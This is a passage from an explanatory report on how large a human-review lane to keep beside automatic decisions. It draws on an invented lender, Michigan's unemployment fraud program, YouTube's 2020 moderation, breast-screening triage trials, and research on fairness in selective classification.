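Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, a prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the model was wrong, which is a form of automation bias. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Predictions might do less harm in a lane where the model is right more often, but a review lane by design contains many cases that the model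 gets wrong.

Bondi and colleagues doubted that their exact results would carry over to other tasks, and a later medical experiment supports that caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw the model's score for some conditions. For others, where the score was usually wrong, half of the clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them.

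On those difficult conditions, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time before the model was introduced, 50% when they saw its mostly wrong scores, and 55% when they saw the deferral message. Hiding the scores recovered some of the lost accuracy. But after a deferral message, the clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without the model. Their rate of unnecessary treatment was almost the same, at 41% after a deferral message and 40% without the model.

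One explanation is that clinicians took a missing score for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had all ticked a box saying that it did not mean this. Another is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Both explanations depend on the clinician seeing some scores for a patient and not others. A loan reviewer makes one decision about each applicant, so the camera experiment is the closer parallel. Still, a lender should check whether a deferral message shifts its reviewers towards approval or refusal, since a small change in overall accuracy can hide a larger change in one kind of error.

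#### Tiredness

Reviewers can also tire when the lane is wide. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* accounts for fatigue in its routing rule. It models a reviewer's accuracy as rising briefly during a warm-up and then falling along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. Each case the software refers moves the reviewer one step along the curve. An unnecessary referral early in the day therefore makes later reviews less accurate, so the software learns to refer the cases where human review helps most.

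The researchers compared this method with four others that treat accuracy as constant. They scored each method on four image datasets by its average accuracy across all possible review shares. The new method scored highest on all four datasets, by about one to three percentage points. Its lead was larger, about four points, in a test where reviewers tired very quickly.

These reviewers were simulated, so the results show that the method works if people tire roughly as assumed. One test did use a real pattern, from a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films without a break. Their misses rose by about half, from 22% to 34%. If reviewers in the invented lender's wide lane became that much worse on average, while those in the narrow lane stayed fresh, the wide lane would lose all its advantage. The average loss of accuracy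 over a session would be smaller than the loss at its end, and a lender can schedule breaks. But the calculation suggests that a lender should measure reviewers' accuracy late in the day before it widens the lane without hiring more reviewers.

### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The program decided some cases by itself and passed others to staff. The agency later re-examined 62,784 findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

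| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency later judged the computer-only findings wrong almost twice as often as the findings that involved investigators. This comparison cannot establish that investigators prevented about half of the errors, because the agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random. If the program referred cases with stronger signs of fraud to investigators, fewer of those findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had contributed nothing.

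The agency was also using a faulty rule, which its staff followed too. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among the first 14,454 cases re-examined that year. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who claimed benefits in January and started a job in March would appear to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

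Without those reversals, the rate in that batch would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Human review could therefore hardly have caught most of the errors that remained after it, because the investigators were applying the same rule as the computer. Reviewing more cases under a bad rule will mostly produce the same errors and take longer.

A reversal does not always mean that the person had done nothing wrong. In the wage-averaging cases, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, which many employers were reluctant to do. The agency also says that in most of the reversals in the full review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The program may have been fairly good at detecting overpayments but very bad at determining whether people intended fraud.

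Investigators could in principle judge intent better than an automatic system, because they can ask people what happened. In the interim batch, 15% of the reversals followed a conversation with the claimant that produced new information. Review can therefore help even if the reviewer is no better at judging the same file. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and left them to trained staff.

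### YouTube: removing videos without the usual reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to check them. In spring 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic kept many of those people at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have removed only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept removals accurate but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it let the software remove more videos without a check and accepted that some of them would be harmless.

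| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal and appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the figure of 41,000 videos restored in the first quarter. Restored videos almost quadrupled while removals doubled, so the number restored per 1,000 removals doubled, from about seven to 14.

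The figures of seven and 14 are minimum estimates of false removals, since people appealed against only about 3% of removals in both quarters. The true rate could be far higher, but applying the 50% success rate to all 11.4 million removals wouldn't reveal it, because someone whose harmless video has been removed has more reason to appeal than a spammer.

Some creators may also not have bothered to appeal, because a wrongful removal did less damage to their channels. YouTube usually gives a channel a strike when it removes a video for breaking the rules, but during this period it mostly did not do so for videos that no person had checked. If fewer creators appealed, the error rate rose more than the restored videos indicate.

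The largest difficulty is that YouTube changed two things at once. It reviewed fewer videos, and it deliberately removed videos more readily in areas such as child safety and violent extremism. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. In effect, the company moved much of its review lane into the auto-decline lane. If it had moved those videos into the auto-approve lane instead, appeals might have fallen while more harmful videos stayed up. Appeal figures can make that choice look like an improvement because nobody appeals against a false approval.

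### Breast screening: varying the share that people read

Breast screening offers better evidence, because doctors eventually learn whether most of the women had cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated replacing one of the two with a three-lane system. The software cleared exams with low scores, flagged those with high scores as suspicious and left the rest to the radiologist.

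The researchers ran the system on past German exams with known results and tried many pairs of thresholds. The table shows results for four pairs, all with the same upper threshold, on 82,851 exams from two screening sites that were not involved in developing the software. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader or system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy exams that it clears.

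| Exams correctly cleared by software alone | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None (one radiologist reads everything) | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Software decides every exam | 84.6% | 91.3% |

Full automation was worse than a single radiologist on both measures, but each of the four mixed systems was at least roughly as good on both. The software was more accurate than radiologists on the exams where its score was extreme and less accurate on the rest. In that situation, the marginal rule favours a review lane of intermediate size.

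As the software cleared more exams, the system missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. If 70 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer, going from the second row of the table to the fifth would mean about two more missed cancers and 190 fewer false alarms. Total errors would fall by more than a quarter, but a screening programme might well consider the result worse. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, whole-system error alone is a poor guide to how large the review lane should be.

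The simulation has three main weaknesses. It used decisions radiologists had made in ordinary practice, so it assumes their accuracy would not change if they saw only the uncertain exams. It included only cancers detected by screening, so it cannot show whether the system would have found cancers that both radiologists missed. Vara, a company that develops such software, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

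#### The cost of automating the last few exams

We can apply the marginal rule step by step using Norwegian data. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women, 688 of whom had cancer detected by screening. The software scores each exam from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated how many of the 688 cancers radiologists would miss if they skipped the low-scoring exams.

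| Exams added to the automatic lane | Number of exams | Cancers among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55,150 | 15 | 1 in 3,677 |
| Scores 6 and 7 | 15,297 | 6 | 1 in 2,550 |
| Scores 8 and 9, dense breasts only | 6,172 | 12 | 1 in 514 |

In total, radiologists would read 77% fewer exams and miss 4.8% of the cancers. The last 6,172 exams removed from reading contain cancers at seven times the rate of the first 55,150, so the average understates the loss at the last step. A programme that stopped after the second step would still cut reading by 70.8% and would miss 3.1% of the cancers. The exact rates are uncertain because the counts of cancers are small, but the increase at the last step is large.

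These losses are measured against the cancers that radiologists found, and radiologists also miss some. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* includes 305 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after an exam that had not led to a diagnosis. The 54% of exams with the lowest scores contained 24.3% of the interval cancers but only 1.6% of the cancers that screening detected. Automating those exams would not have lost the interval cancers, since radiologists had not caught them at screening either, and it would have avoided 38.7% of the false positives.

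A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a more cautious system that automated recalls as well as clearances. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the team chose the thresholds using half of a set of 41,469 past exams and tested them on the other half. The software decided 38% of exams alone, and two radiologists read the rest. The combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled almost the same number of women. But it would have recalled 19% of those women without any radiologist looking at their exams, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read theirs.

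#### Trials with real readers

The studies above reuse old decisions, so they cannot capture the effects of a changed caseload. A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested live reading. It enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, and every exam went through two processes in parallel, according to the trial's abstract on Cancer.fr. One process was ordinary double reading, and in the other the software cleared low-risk exams by itself. Because people also read those exams, the researchers could see which detectable cancers the software had wrongly cleared.

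Radiologists in the second process read about a third of the exams. Together with the software, they detected 15% more cancers than ordinary reading did and recalled almost 15% more women, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The extra detections may have come from the software's help on the exams the radiologists read, rather than from the smaller review lane. The trial supports combining a smaller lane with assisted reading, but it doesn't show what would happen if a programme shrank the lane and gave its radiologists no help.

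The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, reduced human reading less drastically. Its software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and helped them spot suspicious areas, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading, then counted interval cancers, which reveal misses that a comparison with radiologists' own findings cannot. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the new system and 1.76 with double reading, which met the trial's test that the new system be no worse. Since at least one radiologist still read every exam, the result supports replacing some second readings but does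 not show how many exams a programme can safely clear with no reader.

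## Why are automatic decisions more often wrong for some groups?

Automatic decisions can be less accurate for one group than another for two main reasons. The model may give very low risk scores to many people in the group who will default, or very high ones to many who would repay. Or its scores may be calibrated but less informative about that group, which leaves more of its members in the middle of the scale. A wider review lane sends more of the middling scores to human reviewers, so it helps when scores are uninformative but does little about wrong scores at the extremes.

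The error rates below are for the automatic lanes only. Reviewers' decisions can narrow or widen the gap.

### Margins

A case's margin combines the model's confidence with whether the model was right. It equals the confidence if the model was right, and minus the confidence if it was wrong. For yes-or-no questions, Jones and colleagues calculate confidence as:

confidence = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the more likely answer, so it is at least 50%. For an applicant with a risk score of 2%, the more likely answer is repayment, so p is 98% and the confidence is 1.95. The margin is +1.95 if the applicant repays and −1.95 if the applicant defaults. For an applicant with a risk score of 30%, the margin is +0.42 or −0.42.

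Suppose the system sends every case with a confidence below some threshold τ to review. Its correct automatic decisions are then the cases with a margin of at least τ, and its wrong ones are those with a margin of −τ or lower. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin below m, the group's accuracy in the automatic lanes is:

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

The distribution of a group's margins therefore determines how accurate its automatic decisions are at every threshold. Raising the threshold sends the cases with margins closest to zero to human review first. Accuracy rises if this removes a larger proportion of the wrong automatic decisions than of the right ones, and falls if it removes a smaller proportion. Wrong decisions with large negative margins are the last to be sent to review, so a group with many of them gains little from review of uncertain cases.

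### Five datasets with misleading cues

Jones and colleagues tested how this works on five datasets, each with a cue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model had to classify people as blond or not blond. Blond hair is more common among women in these photographs, so a model can learn to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers treated each combination of answer and cue as a separate group. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, and the model was usually least accurate on them.

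| Dataset | Question for the model | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the model withholds more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Rises at times, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A chest tube or other device | Rises at times, falls at others |
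| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Rises at times, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more cases. But on CelebA, the more confident the model was about a photograph in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, when the model withheld half of all cases, the worst group's error rate fell by less than a third, from 35% to 25%, while the next-worst group's fell by more than three-quarters, from 23% to 5%.

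The X-ray dataset shows how such errors could do harm. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

The researchers got similar results when they measured confidence a different way, by randomly switching off parts of the model and checking how much its answer varied.

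#### Comparison with a group-blind system

A group that starts with more errors might be expected to stay behind for a while. Jones and colleagues tested whether the models did worse than that by building a hypothetical "group-agnostic" comparison. At each threshold, the comparison keeps the same number of right and wrong decisions as the real system, but picks them at random from all the right and wrong decisions the model would make if it withheld nothing.

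Suppose the real system keeps 60% of its right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. In the comparison, those percentages apply to every group. A group that started with 65% accuracy would reach 85%, and one that started with 90% would reach 96%, so the gap would more than halve.

The real systems did much worse than this comparison for the group with the lowest accuracy. Withholding uncertain cases mainly helped groups that already had high accuracy. The comparison can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which decisions are wrong, but it shows that unequal starting accuracy did not make the widening gaps inevitable.

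### When does withholding cases reduce accuracy?

Jones and colleagues proved a theorem about groups whose margins have a symmetrical distribution, such as a bell curve. If the model would be right about at least half of the group when it decides every case, withholding uncertain cases raises the group's accuracy at every step. If it would be right about less than half, withholding cases lowers accuracy at every step. In symbols:

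- if A(0) ≥ ½, then A(τ) increases with τ
- if A(0) < ½, then A(τ) decreases with τ

The theorem also requires the distribution to be left-log-concave, which means the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. Bell curves and many other common shapes meet this condition.

For example, suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model decides every case, it is correct in 69% of them. With a threshold of 1, it decides 38% of the cases and is correct in 82% of those. If the mean is −0.5 instead, accuracy is 31% when the model decides every case and 18% with a threshold of 1.

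Average accuracy is usually well above 50%, so withholding uncertain cases generally seems to help. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%, and its accuracy fell as more cases were withheld, as the theorem would suggest. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50%, but their distributions were asymmetrical, with a longer tail of confident errors, and their accuracy first rose and then fell.

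A group can also fall behind others while its own accuracy rises. Cases with margins near zero leave the automatic lanes first, so a group with more errors needs more of these cases to keep up. If the worst group's error rate is four times that of everyone else, its margins must be at least four times as concentrated near zero to match the group-agnostic comparison at every threshold. In simulations with bell-shaped margins, groups rarely met this condition.

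#### Training for similar accuracy

Large initial gaps make the problem worse, so Jones and colleagues tried to reduce them before withholding any cases. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently does worst on. The worst groups' accuracy then rose consistently on all five datasets as the models withheld more cases. It rose at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic comparison, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The training targeted only the groups' losses, but it also made their margin distributions much more similar.

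Group DRO needs group labels for the training data, which many organisations lack. Its success also depends on the measure. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Bu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared models by precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right. Group DRO narrowed the average gap in precision between two groups, taken over all review shares, on three of the four datasets, but widened it on CheXpert-device from 6.4 to 8.0 percentage points.

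#### Groups that depend on the right answer

The CelebA result concerns blond men, a group defined partly by the right answer, so it does not mean that accuracy fell for men as a whole. Bu and colleagues describe the gaps between groups in that research as gaps in recall. Recall is the share of cases with a particular right answer that the model gets right, and it can fall even if a score is perfectly calibrated.

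This happens to the invented lender, where 240 of the 2,000 applicants in group B would default. With no review lane, the system correctly refuses 147 of the 240, or 61%. With the narrow lane, it decides only 111 of these cases and refuses 18 of those, or 16%. Most of its correct refusals had been in the 30% and 60% bands, which now go to review, while defaulters with low scores still get automatic approval. Someone who saw only the fall from 61% to 16% might conclude that the model was overconfident about group B, although its scores are calibrated.

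### Calibrated scores that carry less information

For a whole group such as B, calibration rules out the worst pattern in the CelebA results. Bu and colleagues proved that if a score is calibrated within each group, every group's accuracy rises as the confidence threshold rises. With such a score, decisions made at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in each group, so a higher threshold removes the decisions least likely to be right. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict quantities.

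But rising accuracy in every group does not make the groups equal. The table shows the invented lender's automatic-lane error for each group.

| Review lane | Group A: wrong automatic decisions | Group A: error rate | Group B: wrong automatic decisions | Group B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 155 of 5,750 | 2.7% | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Narrow | 320 of 7,400 | 4.3% | 95 of 1,670 | 5.7% |
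| None | 680 of 8,000 | 8.5% | 296 of 2,000 | 14.8% |

With the wide lane, group A has the higher error rate, even though the score is more informative about group A. In both groups, 2% of automatic approvals and 10% of automatic refusals are wrong. The score picks out many more of group A's bad cases, so refusals make up 8.7% of its automatic decisions, compared with 2.2% of group B's, and this raises group A's error rate.

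With a narrower review lane, automatic decisions become wrong more often for group B than for group A. The system now automatically approves the 10% band, which makes up 45% of group B's automatic decisions and 22% of group A's. With no review lane, the system also decides the 30% and 60% bands, which contain a larger share of group B's applicants than of group A's, and the gap in error rates grows to 6.3 percentage points.

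A lender with the wide review lane could truthfully report that its automatic decisions were slightly more accurate for group B. But this would leave out that the system decided only 46% of group B's cases without human review, compared with 72% of group A's.

Automatically approved people can also default at different rates in each group. With the narrow lane, 3.9% of those in group A would default, compared with 5.6% in group B. A given score means the same risk in both groups, but the approved people in group B have higher scores on average. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) finds that even when scores equal each person's true probability, decisions made by applying a cut-off to them are usually not equally reliable across groups.

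#### How confident errors would look different

Suppose instead that the score is too optimistic about group B's safest-looking applicants, and that 10% of those in its 2% band would default. Group B's automatic-lane error would then be 10% with either the narrow or the wide review lane, while group A's would fall from 4.3% with the narrow lane to 2.7% with the wide one. Group B's error doesn't fall because the extra errors are all among people with the best scores, who aren't sent to review even with the wide lane.

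The lender would need a different remedy in each case. Where group B's scores are miscalibrated, recalibrating them would show that the 2% band was riskier than it looked. In the original example, group B's scores are already calibrated, so the lender would instead need a more informative model or more informative credit files for that group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends this sort of diagnosis more generally, dividing a model's shortfall into several parts, including noise that no model could remove and errors in how the model ranks cases by confidence.

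### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores are less informative about some groups. They used credit records from 2009 to 2017 to test how well mortgage applicants' VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default over the next 24 months. Because rejected applicants had no new mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a credit card or car loan.

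Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC was 7% lower for ethnic and racial minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The invented lender has a similar gap, with an AUC of 0.89 for group A and 0.82 for group B.

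Thin credit files explain part of the difference. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minorities were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative about people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Together, these differences in credit files accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap in AUC, depending on the groups compared.

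The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had defaulted on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, but adding payday-loan records did not reduce the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

A better model would probably not help much. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit files, but training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight had little effect on the gap. This suggests that training methods like group DRO, which worked well against misleading cues, would not do much for people whose files contain too little information.

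Better data could matter much more. In the researchers' model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for both groups cut the gap in approval rates by about half. They also warn that the problem can sustain itself, because people who can't get credit don't build the records that would help them get it later.

Noisy data can also cause wrong automatic decisions. Blattner and Nelson found that default rates varied less with the score among minority and low-income applicants, and their simulations showed that noise alone could produce this pattern. If a lender converts scores to probabilities in the same way for everyone, the probabilities can be too extreme for those applicants. The lender would then automatically approve or refuse some of them when calibrated probabilities would have sent them to review.

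### Does withholding uncertain cases make automatic decisions fairer?

Later tests on data about people have had conflicting results. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prediction depends on which data a model was trained on. They trained 101 models on different random samples of the same data and withheld a prediction if the chance that two of the models agreed was below 75%. In COMPAS, the data on reoffending, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the people, so the choice of model would effectively have decided those cases at random.

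In older census data on income, men had a false-negative rate 6.3 percentage points higher than women. (A false negative here is a high earner whom the model labels a low earner.) Withholding inconsistent cases reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In mortgage data from New York, false-negative rates fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others. The gap grew only slightly, from 0.7 to 1.1 points, but the rate for Hispanic or Latino applicants went from 7% higher than the rate for others to 50% higher.

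Cooper and colleagues concluded that most standard datasets show little unfairness once researchers account for this arbitrariness. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) reported less encouraging results from testing several ways of withholding uncertain cases on five datasets. Withholding these cases lowered error rates, but its effect on fairness was no more reliable than that of withholding cases at random. The table gives the paper's results for a more recent US census dataset on income, with gaps in percentage points.

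| How the model chose cases to withhold | Share of cases decided | Error rate | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in error rates (equalised odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld none | 100% | 22% | 18 | 17 |
| At random | 88% | 22% | 17 | 15 |
| Disagreement between models | 89% | 19% | 19 | 16 |
| Predicted probability near 50% | 83% | 18% | 19 | 15 |

This contradicts Cooper and colleagues less than Rosenblatt and Witter think. Statistical parity compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, and more accurate predictions need not bring those rates closer together. The gap in error rates is a more direct test, and on that measure the methods differ little compared with the variation between runs. Cooper and colleagues' main claim is also that the gaps are small after averaging over many models, which could be true even if withholding cases did little to shrink them.

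Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found that withholding cases widened the gaps in error rates between groups. They used the same kind of recent census data and withheld the most uncertain 20% of cases. Overall accuracy rose from 78% to 83% with one type of model, but the false-negative rate fell for white men and rose for the other groups, leaving a gap of 40 percentage points between white men and black women. Gaps also widened, though less, in data on reoffending in Wisconsin.

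The studies may disagree partly because they compare different groups. Lenders and colleagues compared combinations of race and sex, whereas FairlyUncertain compares one advantaged group with one disadvantaged group, which can hide large differences within each. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly criticises this research because most tests use broad groups, even though withholding decisions on uncertain cases particularly affects small ones. The choice of measure may also contribute to the disagreement. A false-negative rate is calculated only among people who really have high incomes, so it can rise for the same reason that the invented lender's recall fell among group B's defaulters.

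The share of cases withheld can also vary between groups without decisions being less accurate for any of them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. But in *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which tested models that predict students' answers to maths questions, the share withheld was 19–22% for every gender category. It varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes this to older students getting harder questions, which makes their answers less predictable.

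## Does more human review narrow the gap between groups?

Human review narrows the gap in errors between groups if the reviewers are about equally accurate for each group. If they are much less accurate for one group, more review can leave the gap unchanged or widen it. Review also takes time, so a group with a larger share of cases sent to review waits longer for its decisions.

### Adding up each group's errors

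A group's whole-system error is the sum of its errors in the three lanes. With each part measured as a share of all the group's applicants:

group's whole-system error = false approvals in the auto-approve lane + false declines in the auto-decline lane + (group's review share × reviewers' error rate for the group)

The table applies this to the invented lender's wide review lane. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

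| Wide review lane | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals in the auto-approve lane | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| False declines in the auto-decline lane | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Review share | 28% | 54% |
| Reviewers' error rate | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Review share × reviewers' error rate | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Whole-system error | 4.3% | 5.8% |

Reviewers make 83% of the mistakes about group B and 55% of the mistakes about group A, so their accuracy matters more to group B. They are equally accurate for both groups at any given score, but their overall error rate is slightly higher for group B because its reviewed applicants are a little more likely to be in the 30% and 60% bands, where reviewers make more mistakes.

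The next table compares the three lane sizes, with gaps in percentage points. It also shows what happens if reviewers' error rate for group B doubles in every score band while their accuracy for group A stays the same.

| Review lane | Group A's error | Group B's error, equally accurate reviewers | Gap | Group B's error, twice as many reviewer mistakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4.3% | 5.8% | 1.5 | 10.6% | 6.3 |
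| Narrow | 5.5% | 8.1% | 2.6 | 11.4% | 5.9 |
| None | 8.5% | 14.8% | 6.3 | 14.8% | 6.3 |

With equally accurate reviewers, a wide lane cuts the gap from 6.3 points to 1.5. Review prevents mistakes in both groups, but it helps group B more because a larger share of its applicants are in the bands that reviewers take over.

When reviewers are wrong twice as often about group B as about group A, the gap in error rates stays near six percentage points whatever the size of the review lane. Going from no review to the wide lane cuts group B's error rate from 14.8% to 10.6% and group A's by the same 4.2 points. The ratio of group B's error rate to group A's therefore rises from 1.7 to 2.5.

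Extra review can reduce group B's errors and still widen the gap. For example, the 10% band contains 37.5% of group B and 20.6% of group A, and automatic approval is wrong for 10% of those cases in each group. Suppose reviewers are wrong for 4% of the group A cases and 8% of the group B cases. Reviewing the band then lowers group A's whole-system error by about 1.2 points (20.6% × 6) but group B's by only about 0.75 points (37.5% × 2).

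In this example, widening the lane from narrow to wide increases the gap if reviewers are wrong more than about 1.7 times as often for group B as for group A. If they are wrong about twice as often, the gap with the wide lane is the same as with no reviewers. A lender therefore cannot predict how a wider lane will affect the gap without knowing how accurate its reviewers are for each group.

### Do people treat groups differently when they see a score?

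Much of the research on this question comes from American criminal courts, where a judge may see a defendant's risk score before deciding. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how such scores affected people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants its effect differed by race.

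Online workers have less experience than judges and less at stake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied real sentencing decisions in Virginia, where a risk tool recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders. Judges often departed from the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while black offenders tended to get longer sentences.

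Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain the racial difference. But judges can depart from the tool's advice without misjudging risk, because they also consider the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others. The Virginia study is therefore better evidence of a difference in how discretion affects groups than of a difference in how accurately judges predict reoffending for each group.

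A randomised trial with 1,891 cases found no racial difference in the effect of a pretrial risk assessment. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the assessment, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this held across race and gender. The trial measured the effect of giving judges the assessment, so it does not show that they were equally accurate for every group. They could have been less accurate for one group both with and without it.

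#### Removing race or sex from the score

Leaving race and sex out of a score can fail as a precaution when a person makes the final decision. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, used a mathematical model to study a reviewer who starts out overestimating the difference between two groups and revises that belief after seeing the machine's prediction.

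Suppose applicants with a certain kind of credit file have a 10% risk of default in both groups, but the reviewer thinks those in group B are much riskier. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone with that file a score of 10%. The reviewer can take this to be an average of a lower risk in group A and a higher one in group B, and so keep the mistaken belief. A model that estimated the risk separately for each group would give 10% for both, which would contradict the belief.

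Gillis and colleagues proved that leaving group membership out of the prediction can fail to reduce the disparity in a biased reviewer's decisions, and can increase it. If the software makes the decisions itself, leaving out group membership does reduce the disparity between people who are otherwise alike.

In another experiment by the same researchers, people estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education. Participants saw the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates on average, although women had scored higher. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference in their estimates was indistinguishable from zero.

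The participants misjudged how age and education related to maths performance among women, but in the preliminary analysis they did not rate women below men of similar age and education. A reviewer could misjudge loan applicants in the same way without any hostility towards a group.

Gillis and colleagues accept that there may be other reasons to keep such characteristics out of a prediction. Based on their model, the invented lender might also help its reviewers by telling them that a score of 30% means the same risk in group A as in group B, since the lender's scores are calibrated in both groups.

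### Is review a burden or a protection?

With the wide review lane, 54% of group B's applicants wait for a person, compared with 28% of group A's. With the narrow lane, the shares are 17% and 8%. If reviewers are equally accurate for both groups, moving from the narrow lane to the wide one reduces the gap in errors from 2.6 points to 1.5, but it increases the gap in waiting from 9 points to 26.

Whether a review is worth the wait depends on what would have happened to the applicant without it. With no review lane, the lender would automatically refuse all 330 people in group B's 30% and 60% bands, including 201 who would repay. Review gives those 201 people their only chance of a loan.

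With the narrow lane, the 750 people in group B's 10% band would get immediate approval, and 675 of them would repay. Human review can only hurt these 675, because they have to wait and may be wrongly refused. They make up 38% of group B's creditworthy applicants, compared with an equivalent figure of 21% for group A.

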